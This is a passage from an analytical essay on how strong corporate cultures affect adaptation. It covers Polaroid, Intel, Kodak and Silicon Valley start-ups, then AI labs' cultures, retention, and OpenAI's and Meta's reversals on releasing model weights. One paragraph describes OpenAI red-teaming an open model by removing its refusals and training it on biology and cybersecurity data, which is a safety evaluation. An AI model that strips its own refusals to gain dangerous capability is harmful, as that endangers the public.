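Luck may also explain some of the fall in performance. A company that does unusually well for five years has often had some luck, and usually does less well when it runs out. Audia and colleagues did not control for past success when they estimated the harm from persistence. Among the trucking companies, past success predicted a decline much better than persistence did, with a correlation of −0.44 compared with −0.12.

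The samples also leave out companies that disappeared. To be included, airlines had to operate throughout the ten years, and trucking companies needed records for at least nine of them. The figures understate the harm from persistence if the companies most resistant to change went bankrupt early, and they understate the risk of change if reckless changes bankrupted others.

Neither the company histories nor the experiments measured culture. Van den Steen's model predicts that successful companies develop stronger cultures, so a strong culture could partly explain why they persist, but the experiments with students show that success can lead to persistence without a shared culture.

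Audia and colleagues suggest that a successful company could set itself a goal on which it is currently doing badly. Boeing already had the largest share of the aircraft market, so its executives began to look at the proportion of airlines' planes that were new. By that measure, Boeing was also competing with its own old planes that airlines decided to keep. High prices were the main reason airlines put off buying, so the new goal encouraged managers to look for large cost savings. The Boeing case is an example rather than a test, but such a goal lets a company question its methods without waiting for its profits to fall.

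### Founders' models in Silicon Valley

Baron, Hannan and Burton studied companies that did change something basic in *Labor Pains* (2001). Their data come from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, the study Chatman and Cha cited, which covered 173 young technology companies. The project began in 1994 with Silicon Valley companies that had at least ten employees and, with a few exceptions, were no more than ten years old.

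Interviewers asked a founder of each company whether there had been an "organizational model or blueprint" at the start, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. The researchers classified the answers by what was meant to keep employees at the company, whom it hired and how it controlled their work. They found five combinations coherent enough to name. The table shows how many of 156 companies began with each one, and how many of those had a chief executive who described the same model when interviewed.

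| Model | What keeps employees | Whom the company hires | How it controls work | Founded on it | Still had it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the right skills | Peers | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Challenging work | People with the most potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | People who fit the culture | Peers | 11 | 7 |
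| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with the right skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Pay | People with the right skills | Direct supervision | 5 | 3 |

The remaining 70 founders described other combinations. About half of the companies had changed their founder's model in at least one respect, although many were only about six years old. The commitment model, the closest to a strong culture, lasted somewhat better than most, but there were only 11 such companies.

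Founders may have remembered their early ideas selectively. The number of managers and administrators that companies employed depended on the founder's model but not on the current chief executive's, which gave the researchers some reassurance. If people had been inventing models to suit the present, one would expect the opposite. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), an earlier paper from the project, also examined how founders' models shaped the way 100 of these companies later managed their staff.

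### What the changes cost

Employees left more often at companies that had changed their model. In the simplest estimate by Baron and colleagues, a company with an unchanged model lost about 7% of its employees each year. The figure was 11% if the model had changed in one respect, 15% for two and 21% for all three. At 7% a year, about three quarters of the original employees are still there after four years, but at 21% only about two fifths are. (Baron and colleagues put the difference between no change and a complete change at 3.92 percentage points. Their equation predicts the square root of turnover, and they squared the difference between the roots. Squaring each root first gives about 14 points.)

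The people who left were probably the ones who had been there longest. Companies that had changed their model had a smaller share of employees with at least five years' service and, even after the researchers controlled for recent turnover, a larger share with six months or less. Long-serving employees had joined under the old model and had the most reason to feel that the company had broken a promise. They would also be the most thoroughly socialized, in March's term, so their departure might make a company more open to new ideas. The researchers did not look for such a benefit, but they did find that higher turnover went with slower revenue growth.

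Abandoning the star or commitment model was particularly disruptive, and so was moving to bureaucracy or autocracy, though the 12 companies that moved to bureaucracy from the engineering model had less trouble. Some of these comparisons depend on only one or two companies.

In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) followed the companies until June 2001, through the technology boom and into the crash. Of the 154 they could analyze, 28 failed. At any given time, a company that had changed its model was about three times as likely to fail as a similar one that had not. Hiring a chief executive from outside made no clear difference unless the model also changed. None of the 11 companies founded on the commitment model failed.

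Changing the model had no clear effect on whether a company went public. Among the 42 companies that went public during the study, the market value of those that had changed their model under existing leaders grew about 5 percentage points less each month. Hannan and colleagues calculate that after three years, a company with a stable model would be worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical one that had changed. Their calculation leaves out a term in their equation that shrinks any gap between two companies by about 2% a month on a logarithmic scale. Including it lowers the ratio to about 3.6. Both ratios are very large for a change in how a company treats its employees, and with so few companies the true effect could be much smaller.

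The companies changed their models before the measured failures and share prices, so those outcomes cannot have caused the changes. But a company already in trouble might have changed its model and then failed because of the trouble. Hannan and colleagues argue against this explanation because, when the companies went public, investors valued those that had changed their models about the same as those that had not. This gives some support to the result for market value, but most of the companies never went public.

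### Costly change and failure to change

The start-up study measured how much change harmed companies, so it does not prove that strong cultures are slow to adapt. A company can change quickly and suffer badly for it, or be slow to make a change that would do it little harm. About half of the companies in the study had changed within a few years. To find out whether a company is slow, researchers need to know when the evidence first justified a change and how long the company took to respond.

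A high switching cost can be a good reason to keep an outdated method. Suppose a company earns $8 million a year with an old method and would earn $10 million with a new one, but would lose $5 million while switching as employees quit and others learned the work. The company would need two and a half years to recover that loss. If it expects the market to change again after two years, it should keep the old method even if everyone there knows it is outdated, though an outsider would think the company had refused to learn.

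The start-ups also changed their employment models, which are partly sets of promises. People who accepted a job because of a promise have a personal reason to object when it changes. Hannan and colleagues point out that companies regularly replace their products, production methods and senior leaders without threatening their identity. An engineer who joined for the challenging work might not mind if the company dropped one technology for another. The switch would be more disruptive if people had joined because of a belief about technology.

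The study also cannot show what the companies would have lost by staying the same. It compares companies that changed with companies that did not, but the useful comparison would include only companies that needed to change. Hannan and colleagues looked for particular changes that improved performance and found no robust pattern, but they acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect complicated patterns.

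### Polaroid

Polaroid made cameras that printed a photograph within about a minute. It sold the cameras cheaply and earned its profits on film. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, traced the company's response to digital photography and found that its problem was not a lack of technology.

Polaroid set up a group to work on electronic imaging in 1981, and by 1989 it was devoting 42% of its research spending to digital technologies. By 1992 its engineers had a working prototype of a digital camera with much higher resolution than most rivals offered. Senior managers had supported this work because they believed the company succeeded through long-term research.

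The same managers also believed the company had to make its money on film. The digital camera team wanted to make a profit on the camera itself, without relying on film sales. Managers used to margins of about 70% on film saw little reason to accept less than 40% on a camera. Polaroid launched the camera only in 1996, when dozens of companies were already in the market, and filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

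One shared belief therefore helped Polaroid explore new technology, while another prevented it from using what it found. The company would probably have scored high on a survey about innovation in 1990, since its employees were experimenting, but its norm of adaptability applied only to technology and not to the business model.

New leadership did not solve the problem. In 1995 Polaroid's board hired a chief executive from a toolmaker. He cared more about marketing and less about research for its own sake, but he too thought that a digital business would need a product that customers kept buying, such as material for prints. He had not spent years at Polaroid absorbing this belief, so he may have learned it quickly from his colleagues or the company's accounts, or simply found it reasonable.

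Polaroid's managers had a fairly reasonable belief that cameras alone could not support the company, and they may have been right. Many companies that sold digital cameras found it a hard business, and phones later replaced most of the cameras. The managers were wrong to expect that people would go on wanting instant prints in large numbers. The history shows clearly how a belief kept a product off the market, but it cannot show that the product would have saved Polaroid.

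### Intel

Intel's founders started the company in 1968 to make memory chips, and for several years it dominated the market for DRAM, the most important kind. It began selling microprocessors in 1971, but its managers continued to think of it as a memory company. Japanese manufacturers then took over the DRAM market, and by 1984 Intel's share had fallen to a few percent. In 1985 Intel decided to leave the DRAM business.

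The management scholar Robert Burgelman found in *Fading Memories* (1994) that much of Intel's exit from the memory business had happened before senior managers decided on it. Intel's factories could process a limited number of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. The company's rule was to give this capacity to the products with the highest margin per wafer. If a wafer of memory chips earned $1,000 and a wafer of microprocessors earned $4,000, to use invented figures, the planners would make microprocessors. They did not need to persuade anyone that Intel had stopped being a memory company, or believe it themselves. As competition drove down the price of memory, planners following the rule moved more and more capacity to other products.

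Senior managers decided research spending directly, without such a rule, and by Burgelman's account about a third of it still went to DRAM shortly before Intel left that business. This comparison within Intel is more informative than one with another company, because the people, culture and market were the same. Managers moved capacity quickly under a rule based on margins, but moved research money slowly when they relied on their beliefs.

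Andrew Grove described those beliefs in his 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive*. Managers thought that Intel perfected its manufacturing methods by making memory chips, and that customers wanted to buy a full range of products from one company. Grove compared these ideas to religious dogmas. Intel already had its norm of constructive confrontation, but that had not been enough to dislodge these beliefs. In 1985 Grove, then Intel's president, asked the chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered that he would get Intel out of memories, and Grove suggested that they do it themselves. When Intel told its customers that it was leaving the memory business, some of them wondered why it had taken so long.

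A later article, *Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of "The Digital Photography Company"*, offers one explanation for the difficulty. It describes an organization's identity as what insiders and outsiders consider central about it, and says that each identity comes with shared beliefs about what such an organization may legitimately do. It calls technologies that violate these beliefs "identity-challenging". Microprocessors did not challenge Intel's identity while they were a profitable sideline, which may be one reason the planners could give them so much capacity without opposition.

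### Who could act, and by what rule

In both companies, people below senior management had good evidence against a central belief. Intel's planners could act on that evidence because the rule gave them control of the factories. Polaroid's engineers could build a prototype but needed senior managers to approve its launch, and those managers judged the prototype by the belief it contradicted.

Polaroid's managers applied much the same rule, however, so the rule itself does not explain why Intel adapted. They compared the margins on film and digital cameras, and film's were higher. Intel's rule favored the new business because microprocessors were already more profitable than memory. A new product often earns less at first than an established one, and a company that allocated everything by current margins would never develop such a product. In March's terms, the rule was good for exploitation,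 but the exploration that had produced the microprocessor years earlier needed another source of support.

A company could therefore guard against its own outdated beliefs by letting people act on evidence before they have persuaded others to change their view of what the company is. It would have to choose the evidence carefully, because margins revealed the decline of Intel's memory business but would not have revealed Polaroid's problem until film sales had collapsed.

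### Choosing histories by their endings

Polaroid is famous because it failed, and Intel because it became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Business schools use such cases as warnings. In *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, from the Tuck School of Business, Gavetti writes that health-care executives considering a new model of care reminded him of Polaroid and Kodak in the 1990s. Choosing cases for their outcomes can create a pattern where none exists, though his comparison may be apt.

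Suppose 100 companies face a new technology. Half give up their old beliefs and half keep them, and 30 in each half fail, so the beliefs make no difference. A writer who wants a clear lesson will choose from the 30 stubborn companies that failed and the 20 flexible ones that survived. Those 50 stories seem to show that stubbornness makes companies fail. The 20 stubborn survivors and 30 flexible failures contradict this, but few people write about them.

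Kodak may have failed despite being flexible, although people usually blame its failure on stubbornness. Vinokurova (2023, *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*) examined organizational charts, executives' speeches, technical reports and other records from the half-century before Kodak's bankruptcy and found limited evidence of inertia. From the 1980s on, Kodak had separate business units for digital technology. It sold several digital products, supported start-ups and bought other companies with promising technologies.

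Kodak's spending on digital research shows that a company's failure is weak evidence that nobody tried to adapt. But it does not settle what Kodak's managers believed. Spending alone is weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind, since Polaroid also spent heavily on digital research while its managers continued to rely on film.

Company histories are still the best source on how a belief affects decisions, since neither testing students with pictures nor studying airlines' accounts could have revealed the role of Intel's planners. Histories would be better evidence of how often beliefs affect decisions in this way if researchers chose the companies before knowing which would succeed, as the Stanford project did, and recorded managers' expectations while the outcome was still uncertain.

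## Reports on how strong the cultures of AI labs are

The argument that strong cultures slow AI labs down depends on the labs having strong cultures. Public evidence comes mainly from journalists' interviews, former employees' recollections and employment records. Far more of it concerns Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, than OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI. By most descriptions, Anthropic has a strong culture. DeepMind's employees seem divided about their lab's purpose, and there is too little evidence to judge the other three.

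### What Anthropic's staff take for granted

In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that the essays, memos and talks of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had established a "constellation of beliefs treated as obvious, urgent and righteous inside the company". According to excerpts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), employees believe that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people who knew the company's ethos, including several current and former employees.

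Some of these beliefs would be harder to give up than others. Someone who thinks Claude might be conscious can easily become more or less sure of it, but it is harder to become slightly less sure that powerful AI is inevitable. Anthropic has a particular need for that second belief, because a lab that fears powerful AI has a much better reason to build it if somebody else will build it anyway.

Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that he probably spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* that Amodei talks to the whole company for about an hour every two weeks, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. Employees call these talks "Dario Vision Quests". He also answers their questions on Slack.

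Employees therefore know what Amodei believes, but they would in a vacuous culture too. Amodei thought the agreement was real, and said in the same interview that everyone at Anthropic had faith that their colleagues were working "for the right reason". By August he seems to have been less sure. *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) cites a source who said Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

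### Hiring for the mission

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview. One applicant told Mills that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Two former employees said this question was not always part of the interview, though Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, says there has been a culture interview "since day one". The Post saw a text message in which a hiring manager at Anthropic called it "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

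The stock question mostly tests whether a candidate puts safety before money, and people with very different views about AI could pass it. The right answer is also easy to guess. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like this. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. The company may be selecting people who share its norm or people who know what to say.

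If the screening works, it could matter a great deal, because Anthropic has grown so fast. When Ivan Vendrov joined in late 2022, about forty people worked in the office, according to *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026). Four years later the company had more than 5,000 employees, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), so fewer than 1% of them can have been in that office in late 2022.

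Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year since 2022. At that rate, at least 60% of these employees have been there for less than a year. In the earlier calculation of cultural fit, where socialization closes 40% of the gap each year, the average score at a company with 60% newcomers settles at 0.61 if recruits arrive at 0.5, and at 0.84 if they arrive at 0.8. A slow-growing company with ordinary recruits settled at 0.81, so interviews that select well enough for fit could make up for the fast growth.

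### How colleagues treat dissent

Vendrov describes a lunch at which somebody said they were all there because they worried about x-risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or ruins its future. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. That pause was a much milder sanction than the one Lance got at Nordstrom.

A cofounder was more direct after the company surprised its staff with a sushi chef. He wrote on Slack the next day that this set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans. But the norm against luxury was not absolute, as the kitchen also stocked what Vendrov considers the best croissants in the country.

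Before Vendrov joined, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the cofounders had. He said yes, unsure whether the job offer depended on his answer. Such a pledge tests commitment and may also deepen it, much like the small steps that O'Reilly found in strong-culture firms.

Vendrov soon doubted the company's research and commercial strategy. He found the leaders very responsive to criticism, as one would hope in a company with a norm like Intel's constructive confrontation. But he could not win the arguments, so he suppressed his doubts and decided to find better evidence. A junior employee who argues with more experienced people will often lose even when he is right. The leaders could therefore be open to criticism and still hear less of it over time.

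Vendrov warns readers not to treat his account as a description of Anthropic. He had a junior role for a few months, wrote very little down at the time, and remembers the emotional moments best. Some of the Post's sources asked for anonymity to avoid retaliation from the company. That suggests they feared its management, whereas researchers use "norm intensity" to mean disapproval from colleagues.

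### Care, evidence and power

Some of the norms Anthropic's leaders profess should make it easier to update beliefs. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warns against thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way" and calls for careful, sober discussion. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, he promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. Even the question about the stock going to zero requires employees to imagine that the company should stop.

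Others see less openness. One investor called Amodei more of a religious leader than a chief executive, according to The Information's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*. The article's Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), reports that he seldom listens to people outside his inner circle. For example, at a meeting with investors and advisers, he rejected a proposal to improve the company's image by promoting benefits of AI such as drug discovery. But he could reject advice about publicity and still pay close attention to research results.

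A former employee described to the Post a belief that seems more likely to distort judgment. The belief is that because Anthropic is the responsible company, acquiring more power is the responsible thing for it to do. Employees who believed this could take almost any commercial success as good news for safety, and it is hard to say what evidence would change their minds.

In an internal memo from 2022, which has since appeared in court records, Amodei put the chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent. If a lab recorded estimates like this at regular intervals, outsiders could see whether it was revising its beliefs. The Chinese translation also mentions a forecast of a 25 percent chance that AI development would go "very, very badly", but that outcome is vaguer and probably broader, so the similar figures don't show that his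 view has stayed the same.

### Disagreement at Anthropic

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety concerns. On the day the company's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously.

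Anthropic says it is trying to create "a race to the top on safety", in which it shows that careful development can succeed commercially and other companies compete to be safe. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision.

Coxon's resignation is evidence of disagreement about what Anthropic should do, but not of indifference to safety. The people who care most about a norm have the most reason to leave if they think their employer is breaking it. Each resignation also removes a critic, so a series of them could make a company look divided to outsiders while its remaining employees increasingly agreed. One resignation among 5,000 people is weak evidence about what the rest believe.

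### Who stays

Employees who share a company's norms should be more likely to stay. The table combines two sets of estimates. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate the share of new employees still at each company after two years. The other columns are Zeki's figures for researchers and engineers, reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

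| | Still there after two years | Hires per departure | Yearly growth since 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | not given |

The retention figures cover people whom the companies hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Most of Anthropic's growth came later, so its figure describes a small company that has since changed a great deal. If Anthropic hired 100 people in that period (an invented number), chance alone could move its retention rate by about 8 percentage points in either direction. Chance could then explain its lead over DeepMind, but probably not its lead over OpenAI.

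The number of hires per departure depends heavily on how fast a lab is growing. Two labs might each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 a year. If one hires 1,000 a year and the other hires 200, their ratios are 10 and 2, even though researchers are equally likely to leave either lab.

People also stay for money. In a hostile commentary, *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d’Ancona (2026) calculates that Anthropic's employees were worth an average of $59 million each on paper when its shares began trading. Meta's huge offers to researchers at other labs in 2025 provide better evidence of commitment. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that Amodei refused to match them because he thought this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. According to 虎嗅网's *拆解Anthropic* (2026), an article from a Chinese investment newsletter, only two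 Anthropic employees left for Meta, both of whom had worked there before, while OpenAI lost dozens. Those who stayed may have believed in the mission, or may have expected Anthropic's shares to be worth more than Meta's offer.

SignalFire credits Anthropic's retention partly to autonomy and intellectual debate. So even if employees stayed for the culture, it may not have been because they all agreed.

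### OpenAI

OpenAI's best-documented disagreement ended with seven employees leaving to found Anthropic, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Both companies may have had more consensus afterwards without anyone changing their mind, because the people who disagreed now worked at different companies. In March's model, greater consensus would make both companies slower to learn.

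In *The Cult of Anthropic*, the reporter Stephanie Palazzolo writes that Anthropic probably has the most ideologically devoted staff of any model developer, and that some researchers call it "cultish". The Chinese newsletter also contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI. It says that OpenAI had about 300 internal projects at one point, that its researchers looked down on other staff, and that only three of its 11 founders remained. According to the newsletter, Anthropic believed more firmly than any other lab that larger models would keep improving, and concentrated on language models and coding.

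If this is accurate, OpenAI had less consensus and explored more. But the newsletter was explaining why Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, and gave culture as one of the two main reasons. Like Kotter and Heskett's comparison of successful and unsuccessful companies, it described the cultures after the results were known.

*Is OpenAI OK?*, an essay prompted by the departure of OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in 2024, gives a harsher account of the company. It argues that many of the people with the best research judgment had left, and that those who remained no longer felt safe to speak. Management was policing leaks, and employees had learned that they could lose equity they had already earned if they left. The essay is an outsider's opinion and is now old, but it raises a problem with judging consensus from employees' public statements, since people who are afraid to disagree can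 appear to agree.

### Google DeepMind

DeepMind built its reputation on open-ended research, such as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google has since organized the lab more tightly around Gemini, its main commercial model. A former engineer told Nolan that people hired before 2023 had expected to work in a research lab, and that Google then suddenly wanted products from them.

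Long-serving and newer employees may therefore have joined for different reasons, as in the firms that Carroll and Harrison modeled. Three current and two former employees blamed recent departures on a mix of poaching, low morale, frustration with Google's position and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that had fallen to about two. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left.

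The departures from DeepMind resemble those at Silicon Valley start-ups that changed their founders' model and then lost their longest-serving employees. They suggest that DeepMind had a strong research culture, since people are unlikely to leave over the loss of something they didn't value. However, five interviews can't show how many of those who remain regret the change. Some probably welcomed it, and newer recruits knew they would be working on products.

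A quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic. They would be the kind of newcomer that kept March's organization learning only if they brought different beliefs with them, and they may instead be the DeepMind employees who already agreed with Anthropic.

### Meta and xAI

The retention figure for Meta covers everyone from content moderators to lawyers, because LinkedIn does not list its AI staff separately. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports that two engineers joined the company for each one who left, but that ratio doesn't measure what they believe either. Meta staffed its Superintelligence Labs partly by recruiting from rivals in the summer of 2025. Researchers recently recruited from different labs would probably disagree about more things, at least at first, than researchers who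 had passed the same culture interview.

SignalFire left xAI out of its retention analysis because the company was too new. Its later report, SignalFire (2026), includes xAI in combined staffing figures for six labs and finds that the labs' mix of jobs is becoming more like that of large technology companies. For example, 9.2% of their staff work in human resources or recruiting. These figures don't show what xAI's norms are, because a lab could have the same proportion of recruiters as Microsoft and look for completely different people.

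### Applying the older studies to labs

The table sets out what is known about the labs for the main variables in the research on culture.

| Variable | Known for at least one lab | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culture consensus | Descriptions of shared beliefs at Anthropic and of a divide at DeepMind | Comparable answers from a cross-section of employees |
| Norm intensity | A few incidents at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023 | How colleagues now treat someone who breaks a norm |
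| Norm content | Leaders' statements and interview questions | Which beliefs employees can challenge without harming their careers |
| Retention | Estimates from public profiles | Whether people who disagree leave sooner |
| Performance reliability | Anthropic's recent revenue | A long run of profits from a lab's own business |

Kotter and Heskett's ratings would be hard to repeat for labs. Anthropic would presumably score well for having a recognizable style and a creed. But the executives who gave the ratings also had to judge whether a company followed long-standing policies that were not just those of its current chief executive. Amodei has run Anthropic since it began, so nobody can yet tell its policies from his. DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control only in August 2026.

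Sørensen's measure of reliability would be even less useful. His sample consisted of large, established companies, whose returns a statistical model can predict reasonably well. Anthropic's revenue rose by 50% in one quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. A model's predictions for a company growing that fast would be far off whether its culture was strong or weak. The profits of Google and Meta come mostly from advertising, so they would be a poor measure of how reliably those companies' AI labs perform.

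It is also unclear where AI labs would fall on Sørensen's scale of volatility. Anthropic's value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading to closer to $1 trillion nine days later, but his measure would count such a fall as volatility only if the whole market had moved too. If labs were more volatile than the computer industry of the early 1980s, his equation would predict that strong cultures made their returns less reliable, but that part of the line is based on few industries.

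More important, Sørensen's results could be correct for AI labs and still not show whether the labs respond to evidence about their models, because a lab's profits can be steady or erratic whether or not it updates its beliefs well.

The Stanford study of start-ups is a closer match to AI labs, since its companies were young, depended on technical staff and went through a boom. But those companies were much smaller than today's labs, and the study measured changes to employment models rather than to beliefs about technology. March's and Van den Steen's models are easier to apply to the labs because they are about hiring and learning in general, though they can't show how strong the effects are at any particular lab.

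The Post, Fortune and SignalFire did not survey lab employees about their beliefs or analyze their reviews. The reviews that Marchetti and Puranam used end in 2020, before Anthropic existed. Their 95,000 companies may include OpenAI and DeepMind, but any scores for those labs would be out of date because both have changed enormously since then. Researchers could apply the same method to newer reviews, but confidentiality agreements may limit what employees write, and most reviewers at a fast-growing lab might be recent hires.

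A better survey would ask each employee privately how likely specific events are, such as a particular safety method failing on next year's models. The spread of the answers would measure how much employees agree about such beliefs, which the 54 statements of Chatman and colleagues do not cover. Researchers could repeat the survey after new evidence arrived to see how much the answers changed.

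## AI labs' record of changing course on technology and openness

Until someone surveys lab employees about their beliefs, the main evidence of how well the labs revise their views is their public decisions. Since 2015, OpenAI and Meta have each reversed their policy on giving models away, and several labs have abandoned or kept expensive technical bets.

### How to judge a change of course

Assessing each case requires knowing what the lab said it believed, when good evidence against that belief became public, when the lab acted differently, and what else could explain the change. The usual other explanations are competition, money, legal trouble and new leaders.

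The time between the evidence and a lab's change of course is only a rough measure of how slowly the lab adapts. The lab may have seen the evidence privately long before anyone else did, and its published belief may have been partly advertising. If the evidence was weak at first, waiting could also have been rational.

A profitable change of course is weak evidence that a lab has learned anything. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a lab took some piece of evidence seriously or ignored it. A lab that took it seriously has an 80% chance of changing course, whether the change is profitable or costly. A lab that ignored it has a 70% chance of making the change if it is profitable, but only a 10% chance if it is costly. The probability that the lab learned from the evidence then rises from 50% to 53% after a profitable change, and to 89% after a costly one.

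Intel's margins were good evidence about which chips it should make, and a lab that believes customers want coding tools can confirm this from its sales. But a lab can't learn from its sales whether giving models away is good for humanity, a subject on which OpenAI and Meta have both made claims.

### OpenAI's openness

A lab can be open by publishing its research or by releasing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. People can use a closed model only through products from its owner or from companies the owner supplies.

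OpenAI (2015) announced a non-profit that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its founders' emails suggest that this openness was a recruitment strategy they expected to scale back, rather than a founding belief the company later gave up. Three days before the announcement, Elon Musk wrote to Sam Altman that its whole point was to attract top talent. Three weeks after it, the research director, Ilya Sutskever, told them that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He worried that somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could use shared research to build an unsafe AI, but he thought sharing everything was the right recruitment strategy for the time being. Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange while defending itself against a lawsuit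 from Musk.

OpenAI's leaders expected almost from the start to become less open. In a 2023 interview, Sutskever said that OpenAI had been flatly wrong to share so much, but he had already made much the same argument seven years earlier.

The need for money gave OpenAI another reason to be less open. Its leaders realized in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, and OpenAI dates its capped-profit company, which could take money from investors, to March 2019. In February 2019, it had withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the full model that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Although this small experiment in openness had an encouraging result, OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and sold access to it from 2020. Caution could still explain the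 decision, since GPT-3 was much more capable, but so could the need for revenue.

OpenAI moved back toward openness in 2025. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed well and was reportedly cheap to build. Within two weeks, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on this question, though he added that not everyone at the company agreed and that the issue was not its highest priority, according to Fortune (2025). Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI also changed course because business customers wanted models they could adapt and because its shrinking lead made a completely closed approach harder to justify.

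In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. A test it ran beforehand is more interesting evidence of learning than the release itself. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) explains that staff trained versions of the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data and removed its tendency to refuse, as an attacker might. Even then, the model did not reach "high" capability under OpenAI's safety framework. Three independent expert groups reviewed the method. The test could have shown that the model did reach that level, and OpenAI says the results informed its decision to release the models.

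But the test assessed whether this particular model was safe to release, and OpenAI was not risking its main business. The larger open model performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models. Two days after the release, the company launched GPT-5 and kept it closed. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) noted that OpenAI was still keeping its most valuable technology to itself. So OpenAI had come to think some open models were worth releasing, a much smaller change than returning to its 2015 promises.

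### Meta opens, closes and opens again

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter calling open source "necessary for a positive AI future". According to Fortune (2025), he argued that it would give more people access to AI and keep a few companies from holding all the power. He also wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away cost Meta much less than it would cost OpenAI. Doubters quoted in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to weaken the leaders by giving a powerful model away.

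Llama 4, the next generation of Meta's open models, came out in April 2025 and was poorly received. Critics accused Meta of training it on test questions, which an executive denied. Zuckerberg then spent heavily on a new team, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. That July he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 the new team released its first model, Muse Spark. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described it as closed and a pivot from the earlier strategy.

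Llama's troubles were evidence that Meta was building weak models, but little evidence that open models were bad for the world. In The Next Web's (2026) view, Meta made Muse Spark a closed model to protect its technical advances while it tried to catch up with its rivals.

Meta's later releases are consistent with Zuckerberg's own explanation. On the day Muse Spark launched, he said that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta released a small one, Muse Glimmer, in August. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, or weights. The model had extra safety training, and its license lets many developers use it free but limits commercial use. Zuckerberg may therefore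 have believed in open models throughout and closed Muse Spark only for a while.

Along with Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and criticizes the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few should control it. This is close to his argument in 2024 but hard to reconcile with his caution in 2025, unless something had reassured him about the risks. Meta says that Muse Spark Open met the safety thresholds for release, but it had announced months earlier that it intended to release open models.

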